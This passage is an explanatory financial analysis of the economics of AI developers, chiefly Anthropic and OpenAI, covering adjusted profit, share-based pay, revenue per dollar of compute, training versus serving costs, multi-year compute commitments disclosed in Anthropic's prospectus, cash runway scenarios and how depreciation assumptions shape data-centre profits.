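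More price cuts are likely. Sacra reports that OpenAI has aggressively cut the prices it charges software developers, and Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's published margins when it sets prices. Large customers can also bargain for lower prices, and Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026.

### Which costs to put back

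Companies leave some costs out of adjusted profit to show investors how the business would do in a normal period. A reader can test each omission by asking whether the cost will recur and, if the company doesn't pay it in cash, who bears it.

Share-based pay recurs every quarter. Anthropic's adjustments suggest about $1.1bn of it in each of the three quarters of 2026, though the totals for the first two include some charitable contributions. Existing shareholders bear the cost. Suppose Larch is worth $100,000, has 10,000 shares, and owes an engineer $10,000. If it pays in cash, the owners have all of a company worth $90,000. If it issues 1,000 new shares instead, they own ten elevenths of a company worth $100,000, or about $90,900. The owners lose almost as much either way, but the adjusted result shows a cost only when Larch pays in cash.

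Pay in shares should count as a cost when asking whether customers pay enough to cover what it costs to make the product, because the engineers would not work for their salaries alone. The usual argument for leaving it out is that shares use no cash, and a company with no cash problem can keep paying in them for years. That is a good reason to exclude it only when asking whether the company can pay next month's bills.

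The accounts may even understate share pay. Under US rules, companies generally value share awards on the day they grant them and don't update the cost when the shares rise. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5bn in March 2025 to $965bn fourteen months later, so shares it granted early on are now worth many times the cost it recorded. That rise caused an enormous loss on the notes but added nothing to the recorded cost of employees' shares.

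Donation matching is harder to judge. The $2.0bn was unusually large, and employees are unlikely to give away the same amount every quarter. But Anthropic runs matching as a programme, and its first-half adjustments also included charitable contributions, so the cost won't fall to zero. Matching is also partly a staff benefit, since it directs more money to causes employees choose. A cautious reader might count all share pay as a cost and leave out most of the donations. On that basis, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $1.4bn in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue.

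Anthropic is right to count the extra cost of short-term compute, because misjudging demand is a normal cost of this business. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects its own dedicated data-centre capacity to replace the expensive rentals. But a company whose sales grow faster than it planned will run short again, and one that reserves too much capacity will pay for machines it can't use.

The price cuts need no adjustment because they already show up as lower revenue. They are also the item least likely to reverse, since a developer that raised prices again would give customers a reason to try a rival.

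### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic also publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense in the same period. By Parekh's calculation, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, so the ratio was 0.40. The ratio was still below 0.7 at the end of that year. It rose to about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second, then fell to 1.72 in the third.

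Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute expense did improve. In the second quarter, revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute expense was four times what it had been. But a ratio above 1 doesn't mean the company makes a profit, because the ratio leaves out every other cost. In the third quarter, those other costs came to 45% of revenue, leaving at most 55% for compute, so Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even. Without the donation charge, it would have needed 1.50.

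Recording sales through partners at their gross value also makes the ratio look better, because the partner's commission counts as revenue but not as a compute cost. Subtracting commissions of about 8% of revenue would lower the third-quarter ratio from 1.72 to 1.58. OpenAI counts these sales more narrowly, so the two companies could have identical businesses and report different ratios.

The largest complication is that the compute expense covers training new models as well as answering customers' requests, so Anthropic could raise its ratio next quarter by training less. It would look very efficient at first, but the ratio would suffer once customers noticed that its models were out of date.

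### OpenAI on the same tests

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn and costs of about $34bn, so it made an operating loss of $20.9bn, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Serving customers cost around $7.4bn, based on Microsoft's share of about $6bn, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at 81% of the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic were more alike before 2026 than they are in their latest results. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about 0.76 times its payments to Microsoft, most of which were for compute, and Anthropic's was about 0.62 times its compute bill. Anthropic moved ahead only in 2026, when its revenue grew several times faster than its compute spending.

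OpenAI's revenue has also grown quickly in 2026, but so have its losses. The Information reported, as Augment recounts, that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7bn and an operating margin of −122%, which implies a loss of roughly $7bn. In the third quarter, the latest for which figures have come out, revenue was about $10bn and the adjusted loss was $10.9bn, a margin of −109%. If both margins use the same definition, revenue rose by $4.3bn between the two quarters and costs rose by about $8.2bn. The loss grew by nearly $4bn, but revenue grew faster in percentage terms, so the margin improved.

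No one outside OpenAI has seen which costs it leaves out of its adjusted loss. If it leaves out share-based pay, as Anthropic does, its unadjusted loss is larger. Anthropic's comparable figure for the third quarter is a profit of 15% of revenue.

Different ways of counting partner sales don't come close to explaining that gap. OpenAI's wider run rate for September, almost $70bn, was about 40% above its usual one. Raising third-quarter revenue by the same proportion would give about $14bn. The extra revenue would bring equal extra costs, so the loss would stay at $10.9bn, or 78% of the higher revenue.

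### Running a model and training the next one

Developers use compute both to run models and to train new ones. Running a model means using it to answer customers, and the cost rises and falls with use, so a customer who sends twice as many documents needs about twice as much computing. Training a model takes months on large numbers of chips before the developer can sell it. The cost of training depends on how ambitious the developer is, and it stays the same whether the model later has a thousand customers or a million.

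Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of running the service, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. If the margin is negative, growth increases the company's losses. If it is positive, enough growth could eventually pay for training, staff and all other costs.

OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was about 43%, according to leaked figures. Gross margin depends partly on how a company classifies the cost of computing for free users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and a developer that counted the cost of free users as marketing would report a higher gross margin for the same total spending. The split of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggests that the company spent nearly two dollars developing models for every dollar it spent running them.

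Anthropic reports its compute expense as a single line covering both training and serving customers, and outside estimates of its gross margin vary widely. Before the public filing, PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. That can't be right, because a 44% margin on revenue of $11.56bn means that serving customers cost about $6.5bn, and Anthropic's total compute expense was only $5.6bn. Adding roughly $0.9bn of partners' commissions would close the gap, but only if none of the compute was used for training.

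The investor Tunguz estimates a margin of 70% to 80% on serving customers, based on revenue of $50m and costs of $10m to $15m per megawatt of data-centre power. On that estimate, Anthropic spent $2.3bn to $3.5bn on serving customers in the second quarter and the remaining $2.1bn to $3.2bn of its compute bill on training and research. These figures at least fit within the published total, but the calculation is rough, and a modest error in revenue per megawatt would change the split considerably.

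### Does each model pay for itself?

AI developers and their investors often argue that a company can lose money every year even though each of its models is profitable. This can happen because US accounting rules require a company to count research costs as expenses when they arise, so the full cost of training a model counts before the model earns anything. A developer can't spread that cost over time the way Larch could spread the price of its machine over four years.

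Suppose a developer trains one model each year and sells it for the whole of the next. Each model brings in four times what it cost to train, and running it takes half of that revenue. Each new model costs four times as much to train as the last, until year five, when the developer spends the same as in year four. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Running cost | Training the next model | Company's result | Lifetime profit of the model on sale |
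|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | none on sale |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 16 | −8 | +4 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 64 | −32 | +16 |
| 5 | 256 | 128 | 64 | +64 | +64 |

A company can make growing losses even if every model earns back twice its training cost, because each year it also pays to train a more expensive model. If each model's gross profit is r times its training cost, and each year's training budget is g times the previous one, the company's yearly result is (r − g) times the previous year's training budget. If r is 2 and g is 4, the company loses twice the previous year's training budget each year. It makes a profit once g falls below 2.

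In this example, investors have to cover $43bn of losses in between. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in June 2026 that the cost of training was driving companies like hers to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026).

The economist DeLong argues in *Is Anthropic Making Money?* that training never ends. Developers "train and infer, train and infer", where "infer" means running the model. In his view, they have no product like ordinary software, which a company writes once and sells for years at almost no extra cost. He compares them with airlines, which are enormously useful to passengers but earn very little.

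The two sides disagree about how much training a developer needs to keep the sales it already has. In year three of the example, the developer spends $16bn on training. If it could hold its sales steady by spending $4bn again, the other $12bn is an investment in growth, and a company that chose not to grow would make a $4bn profit. But if rivals are also quadrupling their budgets, a $4bn model will soon look old and customers will leave. The full $16bn is then part of the cost of staying in business, and the $8bn loss is the right figure. The profit in year five would be just as misleading, because it would come from selling a model whose successor had fallen behind.

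The evidence on customers favours DeLong. Recent models earn most of Anthropic's revenue, and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, concludes from the prospectus that new models drive its growth. A developer that paused training for a year would probably lose a large part of its sales. But DeLong goes too far in treating "adjusted operating income" as a sign that there are no real profits. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter after deducting share-based pay and the cost of training its next models, so that profit didn't depend on adjustments or arguments about timing, though it was only one quarter.

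Neither company publishes accounts by model, and any such accounts would rest on arbitrary choices, such as how to divide the cost of failed experiments. Company-wide totals allow a rough test instead. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was about $7.4bn. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its compute bill, including new training, by $14.4bn. Even if the whole 2025 bill had gone on training, that surplus would cover it nearly twice. However, Anthropic's other operating costs over the nine months were $15.7bn, more than the entire surplus.

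OpenAI does much worse on the same test. Its 2026 revenue will be about $35bn if sales stay near September's level to the end of the year, and at 2025's gross margin of 43% that would leave about $15bn after the cost of serving customers. This would cover the $10.6bn of research compute it bought from Microsoft in 2025, but not the $19bn it spent on all research and development, which includes the people who designed the models. To recover the $19bn within the year, OpenAI would need a gross margin of about 54%, and it would still have to pay for marketing and the next model.

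## How to weigh compute commitments against cash and revenue

An income statement covers compute that a developer has already used. Developers also sign contracts for compute they will use years from now, and when they rent it, most of the money they have committed to pay appears neither as debt nor as capex. Anthropic spent $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321bn of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

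To weigh compute commitments, a reader can add up the contracts, separate the part the company can't cancel, and work out the payments due each year. They can then divide each year's bill by revenue and compare any shortfall with the cash in hand.

### Where the promises appear

Suppose Larch agrees in December to buy $50,000 of cloud computing a year for three years, starting in January. On 31 December the cloud company has delivered nothing, so Larch owes nothing yet and the contract doesn't appear on its balance sheet. The contract isn't capex either, because Larch will never own the machines. But Larch still has to pay $150,000 over the three years, whatever its sales are.

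US-listed companies disclose compute commitments in the notes to their accounts. One note lists purchase obligations, which are promises to buy goods or services. The note on leases gives a total for signed leases that haven't begun, which aren't on the balance sheet yet. Contracts signed after the accounting period ends go into a note on "subsequent events".

Accountants treat a computing contract as a lease if the developer controls particular machines, and as a service if the supplier can choose which machines do the work. Very similar deals can therefore appear in different notes to the financial statements. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and buys services from Google, but both contracts commit it to years of payments for computing.

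Anthropic reported large sums in all three notes. Its purchase commitments rose from $54.6bn at the end of 2025 to about $265.6bn at the end of June 2026, and its leases that had not yet begun rose from $50.2bn to $321.4bn. New and amended contracts after June added about $245bn. The categories overlap slightly, so the total is approximate, but purchase commitments made up only about a third of it.

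For a company that publishes no accounts, suppliers' filings are the next best source. Cape Fear Advisors found that the data-centre owner TeraWulf had reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky months before Anthropic's prospectus. But filings don't always identify individual contracts. Google counts its Anthropic contract in a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the cloud company CoreWeave announced its Anthropic deal, reported at $6.8bn, in a press release but didn't mention Anthropic in its filings.

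### Why one prospectus produced four totals

Between late September and early November 2026, the press reported Anthropic's commitments as $518bn, $630bn, $800bn and $895.4bn, all from versions of the same prospectus. The table lists the main contracts in billions of dollars, starting with the amounts in the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. A blank cell means there is no separate figure.

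| Supplier | September draft | October and November filings | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | It must pay for any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
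| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | | Five years | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| AMD | over 20 | | | Depends on agreed prices and financing |
| Nscale and Lambda | | about 85 | | Depends on the suppliers' financing and sites |

The $518bn is the sum of the six contracts in the draft column, counting AMD at $20bn. The Reuters story, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, says that Anthropic must pay for about 80% of it whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom together make up about that share.

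Tully counted $630bn in seven contracts after the public filing of 26 October. By then Microsoft's and SpaceX's contracts had grown, and Google's minimum stood at $114.5bn. The seven were probably the four cloud contracts plus Nscale, Lambda and the Broadcom leases. Kahn puts the cloud contracts at $475bn or more. Adding $161.2bn for Broadcom gives about $636bn.

The $800bn in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, is harder to reconstruct, but it probably mixes signed contracts with an estimate. It equals the sum of Tully's $630bn, AMD's $20bn and $150bn for more of Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates the extra TPU compute at $125bn to $150bn and leaves it out of its table of obligations. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, described up to $150bn as still in negotiation.

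Anthropic reports the $895.4bn in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. The figure covers all its purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September, and Rijo quotes the filing's statement that "substantially all" of it relates to compute and infrastructure. The contracts in the table total about $663bn at their latest values. The other $230bn or so is presumably for buildings, power and smaller deals.

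Eight days later the total was $900.9bn (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). If this total also excludes the estimate for TPU compute from 2028, Anthropic expects to buy more than $1 trillion of compute and infrastructure. The latest company total is the best starting point because it covers every signed contract and is clearly dated.

### The part Anthropic can't cancel

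Google's and Amazon's contracts set a minimum and make Anthropic pay the difference if it spends less. If Anthropic has used only $100bn of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3bn. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads the minimums evenly over their terms and calculates about $16.5bn a year for Google, $11bn for Amazon and $6.7bn for Microsoft.

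The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave. In June 2026 SpaceX described it as $1.25bn a month until May 2029, with either side free to give 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the two companies had expanded it to about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the contract now has two parts, and that neither side can give notice on one before January 2027 or on the other before March. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027. Anthropic will therefore pay the headline $120.5bn only if both companies stay until 2029, and most of it isn't a firm obligation.

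SpaceX can also end the contract by giving notice. A reader who treats the contract as optional when adding up Anthropic's costs should treat the computing capacity as uncertain when estimating its revenue.

According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8bn of the $895.4bn is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, leaving $681.6bn, or 76%, firm. But Anthropic can't always use the conditions to get out. For instance, $34.9bn of the Lambda deal ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. If those suppliers failed, Anthropic would save the rent but lose the compute when it might need it most.

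Compute suppliers could well have trouble borrowing. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies for tenants, so his remark is weak evidence. Anthropic also warns in its filing that suppliers may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if they can't borrow.

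### From a total to a yearly bill

A total covering two decades can't be compared with one year's revenue. The November filing lists $70.7bn as due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6bn as due before the end of 2030. The remaining $449bn or so is due almost entirely between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Due, $bn | Average per year, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
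| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

Anthropic's yearly bill is highest in the late 2020s and then falls, because the chip leases and most of the cloud contracts end while the power and building contracts continue. The company will presumably sign more contracts before then, so the fall after 2030 is weak evidence of what it will spend.

The first year's bill is 104% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue ($67.8bn) and 87% of October's run rate ($81bn). Both ratios compare a future bill with past sales. Cape Fear Advisors gives two estimates of revenue for the same 12 months as the bill. The bill would be 86% of revenue if growth keeps slowing ($82bn) and 37% if revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's percentage rate ($193bn).

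Excluding the donation charge, Anthropic's non-compute costs took about 34% of revenue in the third quarter, leaving 66% for compute. At that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue of about $107bn to cover the $70.7bn of compute, roughly a third more than October's run rate.

Anthropic will probably pay more than $70.7bn in the first year. When the first-year total was $69.8bn, Cape Fear Advisors put the longer-term commitments at about $45.8bn and the conditional ones at $4.3bn. The remaining $20bn or so is close to what Anthropic would pay SpaceX by the earliest date it could leave, which suggests that the total is based on Anthropic giving notice as soon as it can. Keeping SpaceX's machines for the whole year would add roughly $15bn. Any compute that Anthropic rents at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, would be extra.

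Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend on compute. In June 2026 it had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, according to Kahn. Even if all of that arrived within the year, it would cover less than two months of the compute bill. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending for several years. Its prospectus says, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

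### What the cash can cover

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9bn in cash, and it spent $482m on property and equipment. The difference, about $3.4bn, is its free cash flow. A company with negative free cash flow is burning cash.

Anthropic also had $95.6bn of cash, $36.3bn of short-term investments and $14.8bn of undrawn credit, or about $147bn of liquidity by Sean's count. That is 2.1 times the first year's commitments. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141bn in total and still has $131bn, so it has used very little of its investors' money. The listing in November then raised more than $100bn (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), which presumably combines the $81.3bn public sale with a separate $26bn placement.

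The ratio of 2.1, which looks low for a company with payments stretching to 2045, leaves out revenue from customers. If revenue were only $82bn in the first year and other costs took 34% of it, Anthropic would fall about $17bn short after paying for compute. Its liquidity is almost nine times that shortfall. It is better to compare cash with the shortfall, because cash only has to cover the costs that revenue doesn't.

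The first-half cash flow is a poor guide to later years, though. Anthropic's compute expense was $8.9bn in that half, and the bill for the year from October runs at about four times that pace.

### Renting buildings and buying chips

Anthropic is also changing how it contracts for compute. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, other firms build and run dedicated data centres for it, and Anthropic chooses the chips and leases or, in some cases, buys them. The first of these sites opened in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build competing models and could put their own needs first.

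This lets Anthropic commit to most of the spending later. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully. If Anthropic reserves a building two years ahead and orders the chips 12 months ahead, only about a fifth of the spending depends on a two-year demand forecast. The prospectus describes the strategy as securing buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments".

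Some of the power and building contracts run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs suppliers can pass on. The Broadcom leases last five years. A gas plant built for one of these sites could outlast three or four sets of chips, and Anthropic would have to keep paying for it even if it no longer wanted a data centre there.

Broadcom is also lending Anthropic some of the money for its lease payments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can issue up to $42bn of notes to pay for the chips, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole $42bn at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65bn. So Anthropic can cover a lease payment with debt, without using any cash that year.

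The shift will make some familiar figures misleading. If Anthropic rents $10bn of computing for a year, its operating cash flow falls by $10bn. If it buys the chips, the purchase counts as capex and doesn't reduce operating cash flow. If it leases chips for most of their useful life, US rules usually treat most of the payment as repaying a loan, and that part appears in neither operating cash flow nor capex. As Direct grows, readers should subtract both capex and lease repayments from operating cash flow. Otherwise Anthropic will seem to generate more cash just because it changed the type of contract it signs.

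### OpenAI's plans and OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's best-known compute figures are plans. In February 2026 the company told investors it was aiming for about $600bn of compute spending by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856bn for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending, so OpenAI's plans may have grown by less than the 43% the two figures suggest.

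Neither figure is a total of signed contracts, so neither is comparable with Anthropic's $900.9bn. OpenAI could cut its plan down to the amount it has already contracted to buy without breaking a contract. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250bn of its cloud services, though the companies may have changed the terms since. OpenAI hasn't filed accounts that would show its total obligations to suppliers.

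The July presentation also forecast that OpenAI would burn $278bn between 2026 and 2030, down from about $305bn in a forecast from May. The forecast burn fell even though the compute plan grew, because OpenAI's partners are financing much of the building. OpenAI will still have to pay rent to whoever buys the chips, and some of that rent may come due after 2030.

The forecasts fit together only if revenue grows about tenfold between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI now expects revenue of $35bn in 2026 and $105bn in 2027, and the July presentation forecast $350bn in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it would total about $880bn over the five years from 2026. Adding the $278bn of cash burn gives nearly $1.16 trillion to spend. After $856bn of compute, about $300bn would remain for staff, marketing and everything else, or $60bn a year. Expected revenue would roughly equal the compute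 plan, and investors would pay for most of the rest.

OpenAI's near-term forecasts worsened in December, when The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expected to burn $45bn in 2026 and $40bn in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 80% above an earlier forecast, which must have been around $25bn. With the year almost over, that figure is close to final, but the 2027 figure still depends on revenue tripling. If OpenAI missed a one-year forecast by that much, its five-year forecast deserves a wide margin of error.

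Outsiders don't know how much cash OpenAI has. If all of the $122bn it raised earlier in 2026 has arrived, that round alone would cover both years and leave $37bn. Raising more has become harder. According to Dina, the company is still trying to close a $20bn round and has given investors more time. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

### When the revenue arrives a year late

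Suppose a developer has $50bn of revenue and expects it to double every year. Compute takes 60% of revenue and other costs take 30%, so it signs compute contracts worth 60% of the revenue it expects in years two and three. Its forecast then turns out to be right about everything except the date, and sales stay flat for a year before doubling as planned. The developer realises this during year two and signs nothing more. In billions of dollars:

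| Year | Revenue expected | Compute contracts | Revenue received | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 15 | +5 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 15 | −25 |
| 3 | 200 | 120 | 100 | 30 | −50 |
| 4 | 400 | 120 | 200 | 60 | +20 |

The developer loses $75bn over two years and then makes a profit. It survives if it has $80bn in cash. If it has only $50bn, it runs out of money halfway through year three unless it can borrow more, even though its revenue is double the previous year's.

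The loss from a one-year delay in revenue depends mostly on the expected growth rate. Let c be compute's share of expected revenue, o the share of actual revenue spent on other costs, and G the expected yearly growth factor. If revenue arrives a year late, the company's profit that year is its actual revenue times (1 − o − cG). With c = 0.6, o = 0.3 and G = 2, this is 1 − 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.5, a loss of half its revenue. If the company had expected growth of 20% a year (G = 1.2), the loss would be only 2% of revenue.

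At tenfold growth, the same formula gives a loss of more than five times revenue. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company that bought compute for tenfold yearly growth would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. In December 2025, according to EconoTimes, he had described the opposite risk, that a developer that orders too little compute can lose customers to rivals. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills.

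Anthropic's figures give some support to that. Compute was 58% of revenue in the third quarter, and at that ratio a compute bill of $70.7bn corresponds to revenue of about $122bn. Suppose Anthropic earns only $67.8bn in the year to September 2027, the third quarter's annualised pace, and reaches $122bn the year after. With other costs at 34% of revenue, it would fall about $26bn short in the first year, with the $70.7bn compute bill, and about $36bn short in the second, with a bill of $117bn. The total of $62bn is well under half its liquidity before the listing. The second-year bill is probably too high, since payments build up towards 2030. October's sales were also already well above the third quarter's pace.

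A longer delay would be much more dangerous. If revenue stayed at $82bn indefinitely and Anthropic signed nothing new, it would lose about $63bn a year from October 2027. The $147bn would run out around the end of 2029. With the money from the listing, Anthropic could last into 2031, when payments on its existing contracts should start to fall.

OpenAI has less room for a revenue shortfall. If its 2027 revenue were $50bn, roughly November's run rate, instead of the forecast $105bn, it would fall $55bn short. At 2025's gross margin of 43%, serving fewer customers would save 57% of that, about $31bn, and its cash burn would rise from $40bn to about $64bn. If it had already committed to the computing, it would save nothing and burn $95bn. The 2026 burn would already have reduced the $122bn funding round to $77bn, so a $64bn burn in 2027 would use up most of the remainder and a $95bn burn would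 exceed it.

### Can a developer resell what it doesn't need?

Optimists reply that a developer with too much compute can find someone else to take it, because compute is scarce. SpaceX told the SEC in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, since it was explaining why it didn't depend on Anthropic and so didn't have to file the contract. But the contract itself is good evidence for the optimists' argument, because SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic and still found it worthwhile to rent out more than 300,000 Nvidia chips.

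Reselling unused compute could greatly reduce the loss. In year three of the example, the developer has contracts for $120bn of compute and needs $60bn. If it resold the other half at 80% of the contract price, its loss would shrink from $50bn to $2bn. At 30%, the loss would still be $32bn.

The resale price of spare computing capacity depends on why the developer has too much. If its customers have moved to a rival, the rival needs the machines and resale works well. If customers everywhere are buying less AI than developers expected, every developer has spare machines at the same time, so resale pays least when a year's delay is most likely to bankrupt a company. The market may already be weakening. In early December, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips.

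A developer also needs the right to resell its computing capacity, which a cloud services contract may not give. Buyers for TPU capacity may be hard to find, because few companies other than Anthropic and Google have software that runs well on large numbers of Google's TPUs.

Renegotiation may be more realistic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose as both suppliers and shareholders if it failed. They would have good reason to accept lower payments or spread them over more years. Smaller suppliers would find that harder, because many borrow against the contract to pay for the chips, and their lenders expect the full rent.

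## How to charge for chips and buildings that wear out

A supplier's lenders expect the full rent partly because the chips lose value every month, even when nobody uses them. Depreciation spreads the price of the chips over their useful life, which the owner has to estimate in advance. A longer estimate raises this year's profit, even if the machines and customers stay the same.

### What the largest buyers spend

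Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210bn on capex between July and September 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In all of 2024 they spent about $250bn. They plan to spend between $720bn and $740bn in 2026.

| Company | Capex, Jul–Sep 2026, $bn | Plan for 2026, $bn | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 | 125% (year to September) |
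| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | 122% (Jul–Sep) |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 | 65% (Apr–Jun) |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | over 100% (Jul–Sep) |

A company whose capex is above 100% of its operating cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3bn of operating cash flow over twelve months and free cash flow of minus $42.4bn, so it spent about $211bn on property and equipment, or 125% of operating cash flow, up from 89% a year earlier. Alphabet's 122% is somewhat too high for a normal quarter, because a European fine and inventory for the TPU systems it sells to others reduced its operating cash flow. Microsoft's share rises to 74% if finance leases count as capex. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) points out that Microsoft was still generating free cash in the September quarter.

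Amazon's $220bn, up from $128bn in 2025, pays for robots and satellites as well as AI, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1bn of the third-quarter total, or about 65%. That total depends on the definition. Fitzgerald's $78.7bn includes finance leases, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9bn.

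None of the four has published a dollar figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft has said only that capex will grow in the fiscal year to June 2027, though it expects to spend more than $50bn in the last quarter of 2026 (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027. That would take growth of about 37%, well below the pace of 2026, but the estimate rests on the companies' qualitative guidance.

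AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) includes only the other four companies in its $730bn total, so spending by Oracle and SpaceX is additional. Oracle told investors in December 2025 to expect about $50bn of capex in the fiscal year to May 2026, up from $21bn the year before. Its capex over the twelve months to November 2025 was about 1.6 times its operating cash flow, a higher ratio than Amazon's. SpaceX spends on rockets and satellites as well as data centres, so a reader would have to separate out its data-centre spending before adding it to this list.

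Some spending on data centres doesn't appear in their user's capex. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41bn, and it will start leasing the buildings in 2028 and 2029. The other owners' share, about $33bn, stays out of Meta's capex during construction. By the end of September, Alphabet had also promised suppliers $924bn of future purchases, plus $152bn of leases and other obligations that had not begun. The purchase promises alone are more than four times its planned capex for 2026.

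### The yearly charge on a one-gigawatt site

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly charge = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50bn, of which $40bn is for chips and other equipment and $10bn is for the building, including its power and cooling systems. If the owner expects to use the building for 20 years and then get nothing from selling it, the annual charge for the building is $0.5bn. The charge for the equipment depends on the useful life the owner chooses for it.

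Suppose a developer rents the whole site for $12bn a year, which is within the $10m to $15m a megawatt that Tunguz estimates developers pay for compute. Suppose also that electricity and staff cost the owner $1bn. In billions of dollars:

| Assumed life of the equipment | Charge for equipment | Charge including the building | Profit before interest and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13.3 | 13.8 | −2.8 |
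| 4 years | 10.0 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 years | 6.7 | 7.2 | +3.8 |

The owner receives $11bn of cash after running costs in all three rows. Changing only the estimated life of the chips turns a loss of $2.8bn into a profit of $3.8bn. The life of the building matters much less, since charging for it over 15 years instead of 20 would add less than $0.2bn to costs.

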